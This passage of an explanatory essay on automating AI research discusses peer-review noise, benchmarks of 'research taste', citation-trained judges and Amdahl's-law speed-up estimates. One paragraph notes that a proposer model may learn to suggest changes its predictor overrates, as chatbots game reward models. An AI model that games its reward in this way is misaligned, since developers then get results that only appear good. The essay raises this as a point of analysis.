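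A single acceptance is weak evidence. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. If a poor paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits three has a 49% chance of at least one acceptance, and one who submits ten has an 89% chance. The number of submissions is known for AI Scientist-v2, which makes its result easier to interpret, but three papers are too few to estimate a success rate. A workshop also has a lower standard for acceptance than the main conference.

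Systems that aim to do whole research projects often still rely on one score. In *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) examined 21 of them, including AI Scientist-v2. Seventeen use a single number to decide which results to keep, how to rank them or whether to continue. The other four use more kinds of evidence, but still combine them internally. Wang and colleagues argue that science has several aims that don't reduce to one another, and that a system that checks only its own score can complete every step of a project without producing knowledge that others can rely on.

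### Ideas before and after the experiment

Telling good ideas from bad ones before trying them could save an agent a great deal of compute. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, measured how well experts do this. They took research ideas about language models that reviewers had already rated, some from experts and some from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and randomly assigned one to each of 43 researchers. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their assigned idea. New reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of 10.

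| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores, but with only 19 human and 24 AI ideas, that final difference could be due to chance.

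The weak link between ideas' ratings before and after testing matters more for automation than who won. AI ideas that had seemed more exciting beforehand tended to end up less so. A developer who rewards a model for ideas that experts like may therefore get ideas that merely sound good. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so the study is poor evidence about the ideas of current ones. But better models don't remove the experts' difficulty in rating untested ideas.

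### Whether a model can learn taste

Researchers call the ability to make these choices well "research taste". *TastyBench* divides it into strategic taste, for choosing the problem, and tactical taste, for choosing how to attack it. In the tests that Kirgis and colleagues call shadow evaluations, people gave the agents their problems, so the agents' failures were mostly tactical.

If taste is a prediction of how experiments will turn out, a model can learn it from experiments. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes training a model to propose changes to the way another model is trained. Running every proposal would take too long, so a second language model, whose weights stay fixed, predicts the gain from each one, and that prediction is the reward. At ten seconds each, 100,000 predictions would take less than 12 days, while the same number of five-minute experiments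 would take nearly a year. The proposer may learn to suggest changes that the predictor overrates, as chatbots learn to give answers that reward models overrate. But developers can check for this by running a sample of the proposals, which makes this the easiest kind of taste to check. The method works only for research whose gain a program can measure.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations instead. They built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period and trained models to pick the one with more citations. Training raised the accuracy of a model with 30 billion weights from 69.7% to 82.7%, about level with an untrained GPT-5.4 at 81.6%. On papers published after the training period, the trained model scored 83.1%. Tong and colleagues then used a judge trained in this way to reward a second model for proposing ideas. The second model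 writes several follow-ups to a paper, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

r = (comparisons won) / (G − 1)

where G is the number of ideas in the group.

The judge's accuracy overstates how much taste it has. One paper in each training pair had significantly more citations, so the pairs included no close calls. The judge also read the abstracts of finished papers, which usually report results that someone choosing a project wouldn't have yet. And citations partly reflect how popular a topic is. Judges rated the second model's ideas as better, but this is the kind of rating that fell sharply when Si's researchers carried out the ideas.

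*TastyBench* used a similar measure and got less encouraging results. It found frontier models quite bad at predicting how fast papers gather citations, and it suggests that citation speed may be a flawed proxy. The two projects used different models and pairs, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

Expert opinion is available sooner than citations. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with reviewers' soundness scores. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, and the team estimates that an experienced researcher would agree on 77%. The model's 95% interval, calculated from the standard error, is 50% to 70%, so the model may be little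 better than chance.

The 77% reflects final scores, which the researchers gave after discussing their disagreements, and the benchmark uses only judgements that they held with strong confidence. It therefore leaves out many of the choices experts are unsure about, where a good second opinion would be most useful. A commenter on the *TASTE* post calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the model had used few tokens and no web search, so both might do better with more effort.

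### Many trials instead of taste

A laboratory that can test every idea has less need to choose well. Clark's description of AI research as mostly "meat and potatoes" engineering lends some support to this. If 1% of ideas are good, 300 ideas picked at random have a 95% chance of including at least one good one. Testing all 300 takes one GPU 25 hours if each run lasts five minutes. If each idea instead needed a project like those in the shadow evaluations, model use alone would cost $900,000, and someone would still have to find any good papers among the 300 without a score to sort them by.

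The trials also have to differ from one another. In experiments by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, a program evolved controllers for simulated robots in a maze. Selecting the robots that ended up closest to the exit worked badly when the route first led away from it, because robots in a dead end beside the exit scored well and the search got stuck there. Selecting robots that ended up somewhere new worked better, even though it ignored the exit. Safdar and Saadeldin blamed the keep-or-discard rule for a search getting stuck in a similar way.

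Novelty has to be defined, however. Lehman and Stanley compared the robots' final positions, which suits a maze because a robot can end up in only so many places. Training code can differ in endless ways that don't matter, such as variable names, so someone has to decide which differences count. A program can also detect when a robot reaches the maze exit, but research without a metric has no such check. Varied trials therefore replace some of the taste needed to propose ideas, but not the taste needed to recognise a good result.

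*AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* treats taste as something nobody yet knows how to train, because the evidence about which ideas are good is sparse and arrives long after someone has the idea. That claim is about present methods, and training on predicted results is an attempt to solve the problem. The poor scores on *TASTE* don't establish that no metric could ever capture good judgement, since they come from one small benchmark, and Anthropic's comparison of next steps suggests that models' judgement is improving.

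### How much the remaining work slows the rest

Suppose AI speeds up 80% of the work tenfold and the other 20% goes at its old pace. By Amdahl's law, the whole goes

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6

times faster. The slow part now takes up 71% of the time, so making the fast part faster still brings little. Even if it took no time at all, the overall gain would be fivefold.

The real shares are uncertain. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers. Six stressed that planning and forming hypotheses are vital to a project, but their descriptions suggest that these take little dedicated time, while engineering and debugging take a lot. Owen asked what would change if an agent could carry out well-defined experiments by itself. One researcher said it would automate 60% of their time, and another said it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". The table uses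 5% for the second answer.

| Share of the work | Overall speed-up if AI does it ten times faster | Overall speed-up if it takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |

These were guesses by eight people in 2024 about agents that didn't exist yet. The agents of 2026 nearly fit that description, so measuring researchers' time directly would now be more useful than further interviews. The formula also assumes that the slow part takes just as long when AI takes over the rest. The researcher who expected to save only hours or days doubted this, because researchers learn which decisions went into an experiment, and where to look when something goes wrong, by writing the code. Someone who delegates the code may need longer to understand the results.

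Given these shares, AI could speed up research a good deal even without research taste. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues this and lists tasks that developers could already train AI to do, such as turning instructions into code, looking for bugs and monitoring runs. Kirgis and colleagues also accept that progress may not depend on agents being able to do open-ended research alone.

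Time is also a poor measure of what the slow part contributes, because a bad choice of problem wastes all the work that follows. Suppose the slow 20% consists of choosing what to do, and a quarter of the projects people choose are worthwhile. If agents also did the choosing, projects would go ten times faster instead of 3.6 times, but this would produce more worthwhile results only if more than about 9% of the agents' choices were worthwhile. If compute limits the number of projects, speed can't make up for bad choices, so more than a quarter of the agents' choices would have to be worthwhile.
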